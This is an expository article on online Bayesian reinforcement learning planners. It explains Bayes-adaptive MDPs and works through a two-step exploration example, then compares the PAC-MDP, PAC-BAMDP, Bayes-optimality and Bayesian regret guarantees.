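# Theoretical Guarantees of Online Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Planners: PAC-MDP, PAC-BAMDP and Bayes-Optimality

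## What problem do these planners solve?

Bayesian reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions and collects rewards, does not know in advance how its environment will respond. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work and revises it after every action. The planner is the part of the agent that uses this distribution to choose the next action. At each step it must either take the action that looks best at present or try an uncertain one that may turn out better. Probability theory gives an exact way to make this choice, but the calculation is infeasible for all but tiny problems. Since the late 1990s, researchers have proposed about fifteen approximations and, for most of them, proved a theorem about how close the planner comes to some ideal. Such a theorem might, for example, limit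 the number of steps on which the planner acts badly.

### States, actions and values

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that transition. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) give the example of an online shop in their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, in which the state describes the customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the product the shop suggests next, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

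A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value $V(s)$ is the total reward it earns on average from state $s$ onwards. If the agent acts indefinitely, this total usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps counts for about 0.35 now. If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, $\gamma$ can be 1. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

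$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

and value iteration solves it by putting a guess for $V^*$ into the right-hand side, reading off a better guess on the left, and repeating until the numbers settle.

All of this assumes that the agent knows $P$. The planners here are for an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. They can also handle unknown rewards, because, as Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) point out in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, including the reward just received in the state turns an unknown reward into an unknown transition. Continuous rewards must first be rounded to a finite set of values.

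### From prior to posterior

The agent starts with a probability distribution over transition models, called the prior. After action $a$ moves the agent from $s$ to $s'$, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by the probability the model assigned to that move, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new distribution, called the posterior or belief, serves as the prior for the next observation.

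For arbitrary distributions this update can be hard work. Most of the theory therefore uses the Dirichlet distribution, for which it is trivial. A Dirichlet distribution over the next states of one state-action pair has a positive count $\phi_{s,a,s'}$ for each next state $s'$, and its density at a vector of probabilities $p$ is proportional to $\prod_{s'} p_{s'}^{\phi_{s,a,s'}-1}$. With all counts at 1 every vector is equally likely. Observing a transition adds one to the matching count, and the mean probability of a transition is its share of the total:

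$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(s'|s,a)\big] = \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}.$$

So an action with three possible next states starts with counts (1, 1, 1) and a mean probability of 1/3 for each state. If the agent takes the action twice and reaches the first state both times, the counts become (3, 1, 1) and the means become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) put this distribution on the rows of a transition matrix, under the name multidimensional Beta.

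The flat Dirichlet prior, which gives every state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution, is convenient but wasteful. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012) use it for their proofs in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, but warn that it suits only problems in which the transitions from one pair are unrelated to those from any other. A common test problem known as the Chain has five states and two actions. One action moves the agent a step along the chain and the other returns it to the start, but each sometimes slips and has the other's effect. Poupart and colleagues count 40 free parameters if the dynamics are completely unknown, but only one if just the slip probability is unknown.

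### Adding the posterior to the state

While an agent is learning, the right action depends on both the physical state and what the agent has seen so far. A hyper-state $(s,\phi)$ therefore combines the physical state with the current posterior, here a table of counts. Taking action $a$ in $(s,\phi)$ leads to physical state $s'$ with the mean probability above, and the new table $\phi'$ is $\phi$ with one entry raised by one. This update is deterministic given the observed transition, so the agent can compute every probability in the problem over hyper-states.

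That makes it an ordinary MDP with nothing unknown in it, the Bayes-adaptive MDP or BAMDP. Its Bellman equation is

$$V^*(s,\phi) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s',\phi')\big].$$

A policy that attains these values is Bayes-optimal. No other way of acting earns a higher expected return, averaged over the agent's own prior.

The prime on the last $\phi$ produces exploration. Poupart and colleagues compare this equation with the one for pure exploitation, which is identical except that the future value is $V^*(s',\phi)$, with the old counts. An agent that plans with the pure-exploitation equation ignores that it will know more later. In the BAMDP equation, each possible observation leads to its own updated table of counts, and the agent uses that table to choose its later actions. An informative action therefore scores higher exactly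 to the extent that the information would improve later choices, and no separate curiosity bonus is needed. Optimal exploration therefore makes no effort to reduce uncertainty that has no effect on future reward, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) note in *Better Optimism By Bayes* that an agent with a low discount factor $\gamma$ also has little reason to explore, since it has little future in which to use what it learns.

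Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the pairing of state and information to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba. In a monograph on Markov chains with incompletely known transition laws, van Hee (1978) recounts how Bellman saw that the learning problem is equivalent to one with a fully known law on a larger state space, and lists authors who proved this under increasingly general conditions. Martin took up the computation in the book *Bayesian decision problems and Markov chains* (1967). Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), treated the problem under the name Bayes-adaptive, using simulation and function approximation, and later papers on planners mostly cite it for the model.

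### A two-step example

An agent acts twice, with no discounting. Each time it chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.55, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know $p$, which is the same both times, and its prior over $p$ is uniform on $[0, 1]$.

This problem fits the form above if the state records the last payoff. The states are "start", "paid", "unpaid" and "safe". Entering "paid" earns 1, entering "unpaid" earns 0, and entering "safe" earns 0.55. The safe action always leads to "safe". The risky action leads to "paid" with probability $p$ and to "unpaid" otherwise. The agent knows all the rewards, and the only unknown is the transition probability $p$, which has a Dirichlet prior with counts (1, 1).

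One detail needs care. Under a strictly flat prior the risky action would have separate counts in each state, and a success at the start would carry no information about the same action in "paid". The first try would then be worthless as an experiment. The example therefore uses one pair of counts for the risky action everywhere, a device that Poupart and colleagues call parameter tying. (For a theorem that insists on the flat prior, one can instead add a forced, unpaid move from each outcome back to the start, so that the agent always takes the risk in the same state.)

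We can solve this problem by working backwards from the last step. At that step, the agent can no longer use anything it learns, so it takes the action with the higher mean reward.

| First action and outcome | Counts for the risky action | Mean of $p$ | Best second action | Its expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (1, 1) | 1/2 | Safe | 0.55 |
| Risky, paid | (2, 1) | 2/3 | Risky | 0.667 |
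| Risky, unpaid | (1, 2) | 1/3 | Safe | 0.55 |

Playing safe first is worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Taking the risk first is worth

$$0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.55 = 1.108,$$

so the Bayes-optimal agent explores. It gives up 0.05 of expected reward at the first step, and with probability one half it gains 0.117 at the second. This is the same backward recursion that Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* for a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown odds.

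Exploring has only a small advantage here, and small changes to the problem can remove or increase it. Exploring is no longer better once the safe reward exceeds 5/9, about 0.556. If the second reward is discounted, exploring is better only for $\gamma$ above 6/7. Adding a third step with no discount widens the gap from 0.008 to 0.075, because taking the risk first is worth 1.725 and playing safe throughout is worth 1.65.

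An obvious alternative that takes less computation is to plan with the average model, the MDP whose transition probabilities are the posterior means. At every step, the agent updates its counts, solves that MDP as if it were the true one, and takes the best action. Poupart and colleagues named this baseline EXPLOIT. Duff and Barto trace the heuristic to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who had already noted that a good policy that looks bad at first may never be tried, so the agent may never learn that it is good.

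The average model has $p = 0.5$, which is less than 0.55, so EXPLOIT plays safe. Playing safe yields no evidence about $p$, so the counts stay at (1, 1) and EXPLOIT plays safe again, earning 1.10 in total. The loss is trivial over two steps, but EXPLOIT would still be playing safe after two thousand. Averaged over the prior, an agent that knew $p$ would earn about 0.10 more per step than one that always plays safe.

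EXPLOIT does not always fail this way. Poupart and colleagues ran it on the Chain for 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 500 runs. An agent that already has the true model can expect to earn 3,677. EXPLOIT earned 3,642 when both actions shared one slip probability, because every action is then equally informative and there is no need to explore. It earned 3,257 when each action had its own slip probability, and 3,078 when the dynamics were completely unknown.

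EXPLOIT learns from experience but does not plan to learn. An example in *Beyond Markovian* (2025), which applies the BAMDP to reasoning in language models, shows the value of learning from experience alone. A reward sits at one unknown leaf of a binary tree of depth $T$, and the agent can return to the root after each miss. A fixed policy that looks only at the current node visits the same leaf every time and succeeds with probability $1/2^T$. A policy that rules out each leaf after a miss eventually finds the reward. EXPLOIT would also rule out leaves, and would do as well as the Bayes-optimal agent in this tree. The two-step example is the harder test because the agent gets the evidence only if it first accepts a lower expected reward.

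Even the Bayes-optimal agent can earn less on average than one that knows the true model from the start. If the agent knew $p$, it would take the risk whenever $p$ exceeded 0.55, and its two-step return averaged over the prior would be 1.3025 instead of 1.108. The Bayes-optimal value is the highest average return over all models that a single policy can achieve, where the policy may react to observations. The true-model optimum uses the best policy for each model before averaging, so it is always at least as high. A theorem about a planner must specify which of these two values is the benchmark.

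### How hyper-states multiply

Planners need approximations because the table, which has only three rows in the two-step example, grows exponentially with the horizon. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ reachable hyper-states at horizon $t$ when every state can follow every other. This is the count for a single fixed plan. A planner that compares actions faces $|S||A|$ branches at every step, and $(|S||A|)^t$ over $t$ steps. For two states and two actions, that is about a million branches after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty.

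Duff's thesis likewise describes the growth as exponential in the horizon. The number of branches does grow exponentially, but there are fewer distinct hyper-states because the counts don't record the order of past transitions. With two states and two actions there are eight counts, and after ten steps they can add up to ten in at most 19,448 ways. For a fixed problem this number grows as a power of the horizon, here the seventh, which a modern computer can handle up to a point. Larger problems quickly become unmanageable. The Chain has fifty counts under a flat prior, and after twenty steps the same formula allows up to about $10^{17}$ tables of counts.

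The set of hyper-states is infinite when the problem has no fixed horizon, however small the original MDP. Van Hee reports that Martin's examples with only two states and two actions were very time-consuming, and that Satia and Lave still regarded four states and two actions as a problem of moderate size in 1973.

Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, quantify the computation needed in a different setting, where the agent has a finite list $\Theta$ of candidate models and a grid of allowed posteriors. Exact value iteration then takes on the order of $|X||A||S||\Theta|H$ operations, where $X$ is the set of hyper-states and $H$ is the horizon, and $X$ is very large if the grid is fine. They also observe that the hard part of the problem can end early, because only ordinary planning remains once the posterior has concentrated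 on one model. Guez and colleagues identify another obstacle, unrelated to size. The transition probabilities of the BAMDP are averages over the posterior, and these averages have no closed form outside simple families such as the Dirichlet.

### Planning online

An offline planner does its computing before the agent starts, and has to prepare an action for every hyper-state that might come up. BEETLE, the algorithm of Poupart and colleagues, computes an approximate policy offline from a sample of reachable hyper-states, so the running agent only has to update its counts and look up an action. An online planner computes between actions. It plans from the agent's current hyper-state, and plans again after the agent has acted and observed the result. It does no planning for histories that did not occur, but it has to compute while the environment waits.

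The simplest online method is forward search, described by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues. The planner builds a tree of all hyper-states within $d$ steps of the current one and assigns a default value to those at the bottom. It then applies the Bellman equation from the bottom up, takes the best action at the top, and discards the tree. Other online planners simplify this search, and some build no tree at all.

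The planners differ in five design choices: how deep they search, which actions they try at each hyper-state, which next states they follow, whether and how they sample models from the posterior, and what value they assume where the search stops (the leaf heuristic). In the two-step example, each of these choices can change the decision.

A search that discards actions with a low immediate mean reward never finds the benefit of the risky action. A search that follows only one randomly drawn outcome of the risky action values that action at 1.167 if the draw is "paid" and at 1.05 if it is "unpaid", so chance decides whether the agent explores. A planner that draws a single value of $p$ from the posterior and treats it as true chooses the risky action whenever the draw is above 0.55, which happens 45 percent of the time. How deep a search must go depends on the values it gives the leaves. A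 search of depth one with zero at the leaves compares 0.55 with 0.5 and chooses the safe action. If it instead gives each leaf the value of the average model under that leaf's updated counts, it values the risky action at 1.108, which is exact because exploring has no benefit when only one step remains.

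## What does each guarantee promise, and can one planner have them all?

Theorems about planners differ in their benchmark, the source of the randomness behind "with high probability", and the quantity they count. The benchmark is either the Bayes-optimal value (1.108 in the two-step example) or the true model's optimal value (1.3025). The quantity may be steps in the real environment, simulations between those steps, or lost reward.

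### Four definitions

"PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct", a standard from the theory of learning from examples. Kakade adapted it to reinforcement learning in a doctoral thesis of 2003, and Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a definition in common use. They treat the whole learning algorithm as a single policy whose actions depend on the agent's history. Let $V_M^{\text{alg}}(s_t)$ be the expected discounted return, in the true MDP $M$, of carrying on with the algorithm from step $t$. A step is bad if this value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the true-model optimum $V_M^*(s_t)$. The sample complexity is the number of bad steps in an infinite run, and an algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every MDP $M$ and every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$,

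$$\Pr\Big(\#\{t : V_M^{\text{alg}}(s_t) < V_M^*(s_t)-\varepsilon\}\;\le\; F\big(S,A,\tfrac1\varepsilon,\tfrac1\delta,\tfrac1{1-\gamma}\big)\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Here $F$ is a polynomial, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, as in all later bounds. The guarantee involves no prior. It holds in any fixed MDP and from any starting state, as *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states explicitly. The probability is over the environment's random transitions and rewards and any random choices the agent makes.

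PAC-BAMDP keeps this form and changes the benchmark. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, introduced the idea, and Araya-López and colleagues gave it the name. Both sides of the comparison are now averages over the posterior. Write $V^{\text{alg}}(s_t,\phi_t)$ for the mean of $V_M^{\text{alg}}(s_t)$ when $M$ follows the current posterior. An algorithm is PAC-BAMDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

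$$V^{\text{alg}}(s_t,\phi_t)\;\ge\;V^*(s_t,\phi_t)-\varepsilon$$

on all but polynomially many real steps. Araya-López and colleagues point out that the two definitions settle for approximation for different reasons. Nobody can find the true-model optimum from a finite amount of data, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy is merely too expensive to compute.

Their definition does not specify what the probability of $1-\delta$ ranges over. The proofs work if nature draws the true MDP from the agent's prior. Asmuth and Littman (2012) adopt this interpretation in *Learning is planning*, and under it PAC-BAMDP is the PAC-MDP property applied to the BAMDP. The proofs need this assumption because they take the probability, computed from the agent's beliefs, that it will soon reach something unfamiliar, and then limit how often that can happen. If the true MDP is fixed and the prior makes it very improbable,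 the believed probability can stay high while the event never occurs, and the number of bad steps then has no limit.

Convergence to Bayes-optimality concerns a single decision. The planner sits at hyper-state $(s,\phi)$, runs $N$ simulations and returns an action $a_N$. Let $Q^*(s,\phi,a)$ be the value of taking $a$ now and acting Bayes-optimally afterwards. The planner converges if, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

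$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\Pr\big(Q^*(s,\phi,a_N) < V^*(s,\phi)-\varepsilon\big)=0.$$

The probability is only over the planner's own sampling, and the definition counts simulations, not real steps. Getting close to the limit can take many simulations. In the two-step example, the risky action beats the safe one by 1/120. A planner that already knows the right second action can estimate the risky action's value by averaging simulated returns. Each return has a standard deviation of about 0.65, so the planner needs about 6,000 simulations to bring its standard error down to 1/120.

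Bayesian regret is the usual measure for planners that act on one model drawn from the posterior. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define ordinary regret for a task that restarts in episodes as the sum of the amounts by which the agent's policies fall short of the best policy. Averaging that sum over the prior $\phi_0$ gives

$$\text{BR}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\phi_0}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(V_M^*(s_k)-V_M^{\pi_k}(s_k)\big)\Big],$$

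where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $s_k$ is the first state of that episode. A bound is informative if it grows more slowly than $T$, because the average loss per episode then goes to zero. The benchmark term does not depend on the agent, so over a fixed span the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one with the highest expected return, which is the Bayes-optimal policy for that span. If the two-step example counts as one episode, the Bayes-optimal agent has a Bayesian regret of 0.194 and EXPLOIT has 0.2025.

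| Guarantee | Benchmark | Probability ranges over | Quantity counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-MDP | True-model optimum | Transitions, rewards and the agent's choices, in any fixed MDP | Real steps more than $\varepsilon$ below the benchmark |
| PAC-BAMDP | Bayes-optimal value | The same, in an MDP drawn from the prior | Real steps more than $\varepsilon$ below the benchmark |
| Convergence to Bayes-optimality | Bayes-optimal value | The planner's own sampling | Simulations before one real step |
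| Bayesian regret | True-model optimum | An MDP drawn from the prior, then as for PAC-MDP | Reward lost over $T$ steps or episodes |

### When the bad steps occur

A PAC bound limits the number of bad steps but not their timing or severity. In the original PAC model, as Strehl and colleagues note, a learner makes all its mistakes in a training phase and then commits to an answer. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such phase. It may act almost perfectly for a million steps, then go through a door that rarely opens and start making mistakes again in the room behind it. Kolter and Ng see an advantage in allowing late mistakes, because the theorems then need no assumption about how quickly the agent can reach every part of the environment.

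The PAC-MDP criterion also compares the agent with the best possible value from its current state. If an action leads irreversibly to a state that never gives any reward, the best possible value there is zero. The trapped agent is therefore exactly optimal at every later step, and the choice that trapped it adds only a few bad steps to the count. R-MAX, a standard PAC-MDP planner, treats each action as excellent until it has tried that action many times, so it will enter the trap and its guarantee will still hold. A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior includes the possibility of a trap accounts for that danger before acting.

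### Three conditions that make a planner PAC-MDP

Strehl and colleagues derive their bounds from one general theorem, which covers any algorithm that keeps a value estimate $Q_t(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The highest estimate in state $s$ is $V_t(s)$, and the resulting policy is $\pi_t$. At each step, the set $K_t$ contains the known pairs, which may change only when the agent revises an estimate or visits an unknown pair.

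The proof uses an imaginary MDP, $M_K$, that has the true transitions and rewards at every known pair. At an unknown pair it pays out the agent's current estimate $Q_t(s,a)$, and nothing further happens. With probability at least $1-\delta$, three conditions must hold at all states and steps:

- Optimism: $V_t(s)\ge V^*(s)-\varepsilon$.
- Accuracy: $V_t(s)-V^{\pi_t}_{M_K}(s)\le\varepsilon$.
- Bounded discoveries: the number of revised estimates plus the number of visits to unknown pairs never exceeds a limit $\zeta$.

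The agent's behaviour is then within $4\varepsilon$ of the true-model optimum, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, on all but

$$O\left(\frac{V_{\max}\,\zeta}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac1\delta\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

steps, where $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the estimates.

To see why, look ahead $H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ steps, far enough that later rewards matter by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $W$ be the event that the agent makes a discovery within those $H$ steps, meaning that it revises an estimate or visits an unknown pair. Unless $W$ happens, the agent's experience in the real MDP is the same as it would be in $M_K$, and if $W$ does happen the loss is at most $2V_{\max}$. Accuracy then connects $M_K$ to the agent's estimate, and optimism connects the estimate to the optimum:

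$$V^{\text{alg}}(s_t)\;\ge\;V^{\pi_t}_{M_K}(s_t)-\varepsilon-2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\;\ge\;V_t(s_t)-2\varepsilon-2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\;\ge\;V^*(s_t)-3\varepsilon-2V_{\max}\Pr(W).$$

If $\Pr(W)$ is below $\varepsilon/(2V_{\max})$, the agent is within $4\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Any step where it does worse, a bad step, therefore has at least an $\varepsilon/(2V_{\max})$ chance of leading to a discovery within $H$ steps. The agent can make at most $\zeta$ discoveries, so bad steps eventually stop. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $V_{\max}$ is 10 and $H$ is 46, so each bad step has at least a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a discovery within the next 46 steps. That allows on the order of 9,200 bad steps per discovery.

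So an optimistic agent either earns the reward it predicts or soon learns why it does not. A pessimistic agent lacks this guarantee. In the two-step example, EXPLOIT fails the optimism condition whenever $p$ is well above 0.55, so it never corrects its estimate.

R-MAX satisfies all three conditions. It assigns the highest possible value to every pair that it has visited fewer than $m$ times, and it uses the observed frequencies for the rest. It therefore visits unknown pairs at most $mSA$ times in total. Asmuth and Littman prove a PAC-BAMDP guarantee by applying the same conditions to the BAMDP. Because the BAMDP has infinitely many hyper-states, their agent ignores further data about a pair after $N$ observations, so its beliefs change at most $NSA$ times.

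### How many bad steps are unavoidable

The best bounds in 2009 were large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Strehl and colleagues proved a bound of $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ for R-MAX, where the $S^2A$ comes from having to estimate every transition probability accurately. For Delayed Q-learning, which stores value estimates but no model, they proved $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$. They also showed that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ steps, but could not say whether a $1/\varepsilon^3$ dependence was necessary. Kolter and Ng quoted bounds of the same order that year, with a horizon $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. They argued that a planner measured against a Bayesian benchmark can need fewer steps, and supported this with a bound of order $SAH^6/\varepsilon^2$ for their own planner, BEB.

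Those non-Bayesian figures have since been superseded. Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) matched the upper and lower bounds, up to logarithms, for problems in which each action has few possible outcomes. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) gives the lower bound as $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ and proves an upper bound that matches it, up to logarithms, once $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(S(1-\gamma))$. The table evaluates these bounds, without constants or logarithms, for a problem the size of the Chain (five states, two actions), with rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the largest possible value.

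| Result | Bound on the number of bad steps | Value for the Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning, 2009 | $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| R-MAX, 2009 | $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ | 50,000,000 |
| EUBRL, 2025 | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)+S^2A/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2)$ | 15,000 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ | 10,000 |

Ma and Lee describe their bound as the first nearly optimal one of this kind for an agent that has to explore, but *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) had already reported a sample complexity of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ from earlier work. They also define a bad step slightly differently, evaluating the agent's current policy as if the agent stopped learning.

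For tasks that restart every $H$ steps, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an optimal rate of $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an optimal rate of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ appears when the transition probabilities may differ at each step of an episode, which in effect multiplies the number of states by $H$. Neither rate carries over to the discounted problem, because an episode that is good as a whole can still contain bad steps.

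*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) goes further and determines the sample complexity up to constant factors, but it assumes a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query at any state-action pair. The bound counts these queries, and the learner never has to travel to an unfamiliar state or lose reward on the way.

These results undo the 2009 argument that a Bayesian benchmark allows smaller bounds. For small $\varepsilon$, the best non-Bayesian bound is about $H^3$ times smaller than BEB's, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, even though its benchmark is at least as high on average. The case for a Bayesian benchmark must now rest on the reward the agent collects.

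Non-Bayesian planners can also use some prior knowledge. Strehl and colleagues let R-MAX start from any estimate $U(s,a)$ that is certain not to be below the true optimal value, instead of from the highest possible value. Only state-action pairs with $U(s,a)\ge V^*(s)-\varepsilon$ count towards the PAC-MDP bound, so the agent need not explore actions it can already rule out.

### A bonus that shrinks too fast

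Many planners achieve optimism by adding a bonus to the reward of each action, and the bonus shrinks as the number $n$ of observations grows. BEB adds $\beta/(1+n)$ for a constant $\beta$, while MBIE-EB, a PAC-MDP planner of similar design, adds $\beta/\sqrt n$. Kolter and Ng proved that a planner is not PAC-MDP if its bonus is at most $\beta/n^{q}$ for some $q>1/2$, so BEB is not PAC-MDP.

The proof uses a problem with one state and two actions. Action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, but the agent does not know this probability. Action $a_2$ always gives a reward of $3/4-\varepsilon_0$, and the agent knows this. The best policy is always to take $a_1$.

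After $n$ tries of $a_1$, the average payoff has a standard error of $\sqrt3/(4\sqrt n)$. For the estimate plus the bonus to fall short of 3/4 by at least $\beta/n^{q}$, it is enough for the average to be $2\beta/n^{q}$ too low. Measured in standard errors, that shortfall is

$$\frac{2\beta}{n^{q}}\cdot\frac{4\sqrt n}{\sqrt3}=\frac{8\beta}{\sqrt3\,n^{\,q-1/2}},$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows, because $q$ is above 1/2. Once it is at most one standard error, an average that low has a probability above 0.15. If $\varepsilon_0$ equals $\beta/n^{q}$ at that point, the unlucky agent switches to $a_2$. It then gets no more evidence about $a_1$, so the estimate and the bonus both stay where they are, and it takes $a_2$ forever.

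For a bonus of $1/n$, the formula gives $n\ge 64/3$, or 22 tries, and $\varepsilon_0=3/64$, so $a_2$ gives a reward of 0.703. If $a_1$ has succeeded in at most 14 of 22 tries, its estimate plus the bonus is at most 15/22, or 0.682, and the agent prefers $a_2$. The probability of so few successes is 0.16.

The loss in this example is small, as Kolter and Ng acknowledge. For $q=1$ the gap is $3/(64\beta)$, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows. But PAC-MDP has to hold for every $\varepsilon$, so even a small permanent loss violates it.

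With a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt n$, the agent becomes pessimistic only when the average is at least $4\beta/\sqrt3$ standard errors too low, whatever the value of $n$. For $\beta=1$ that happens at any given $n$ with a probability of about 1 percent, and for $\beta=2$ it almost never does. A large enough $\beta$ therefore keeps the probability of failure below $\delta$, provided that the agent stops learning about an action after a fixed number of tries. Over an unlimited number of tries, even this bonus would eventually be too small.

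A $1/n$ bonus is enough for the Bayesian planner because it only has to cover what the agent can gain from learning on average over its posterior. Kolter and Ng limit this gain by showing that one more observation changes the mean probabilities of a Dirichlet distribution by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total, where $n$ includes the prior counts. Suppose an action has succeeded on half of 100 tries. The next observation will move the estimate of its success probability $p$ by about 0.005, but the posterior standard deviation of $p$ is still about 0.05. A PAC-MDP planner has to allow for the 0.05, because the true $p$ may be that far from the estimate.

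### A Bayes-optimal agent can stop too soon

BEB's failure does not come from its approximation, since Kolter and Ng state that exact Bayesian exploration is not PAC-MDP either. A longer version of the two-step example shows why. The agent now chooses between the two actions forever, with $\gamma=0.9$ and the same uniform prior over $p$. Playing safe forever is worth $0.55/0.1 = 5.5$. Taking the risky action once, then repeating it forever if it pays and playing safe forever otherwise, is worth 5.975, so the Bayes-optimal agent starts with the risky action.

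Suppose the first try fails. The counts are now (1, 2) and the mean of $p$ is 1/3. If a second try also failed, the best continuation would be to play safe forever, for 5.5. If it succeeded, the counts would be (2, 2), and even an agent that then learned the exact value of $p$ for free could expect no more than 6.206. A second try is therefore worth at most

$$\tfrac13+0.9\left(\tfrac13\cdot 6.206+\tfrac23\cdot 5.5\right)=5.495,$$

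which is less than 5.5. The Bayes-optimal agent plays safe after a single failure, and because the safe action yields no evidence, it does so forever.

If the true $p$ is 0.9, the first try fails with probability 0.1. After that failure, the agent's value is 5.5 at every step, while the true-model optimum is 9. No polynomial bound can hold with $\delta=0.05$, so the agent is not PAC-MDP, although it makes no mistakes by the Bayesian benchmark. If $p$ comes from the prior, the agent abandons a better action after the first try in about one run in ten. The average loss over all runs is 0.015 per step forever (0.10 for EXPLOIT), so the agent's Bayesian regret also grows in proportion to $T$. A higher $\gamma$ makes the agent more patient, but for any $\gamma$ below 1, a long enough run of failures makes it abandon the action.

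The economist Rothschild proved in 1974 that a shop choosing optimally between two prices, without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each, may settle permanently on the less profitable one. Li's 2009 doctoral thesis, *A unifying framework for computational reinforcement learning theory*, gives an example of a Bayes-optimal agent that stops learning too early.

PAC-MDP planners make the opposite mistake and explore too much. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sampling error, requires 738 tries to estimate $p$ to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. An agent that makes all these tries earns 0.5 per try on average over the prior, so its return at $\gamma=0.9$ is 5.00. This is less than it would earn by never exploring, and well below the Bayes-optimal agent's return of at least 5.975. Asmuth and Littman conclude that PAC-MDP algorithms over-explore, while near Bayes-optimal ones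 explore "just the right amount, according to the prior".

The Bayesian and PAC-MDP benchmarks differ in how much weight they give the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, step 738 has almost no weight, so no present sacrifice for its sake is worthwhile. The PAC-MDP count gives step 738 the same weight as the first, so a permanent mistake is the worst possible outcome, and 738 exploratory tries are worthwhile to avoid one. The Bayesian benchmark therefore suits an agent with a short horizon and a trustworthy prior, while the PAC-MDP benchmark suits a system that will run for a very long time or whose designers have little confidence in the prior.

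### Which guarantees fit together

In the example above, no planner can be both exactly Bayes-optimal and PAC-MDP, so a planner that converges to Bayes-optimal behaviour cannot remain PAC-MDP as its simulation budget grows. Asmuth and Littman describe their planner as Bayes-optimal with unlimited computation and no worse than a PAC-MDP algorithm at the minimum budget. In this example, increasing the budget gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best action in exchange for a higher expected return.

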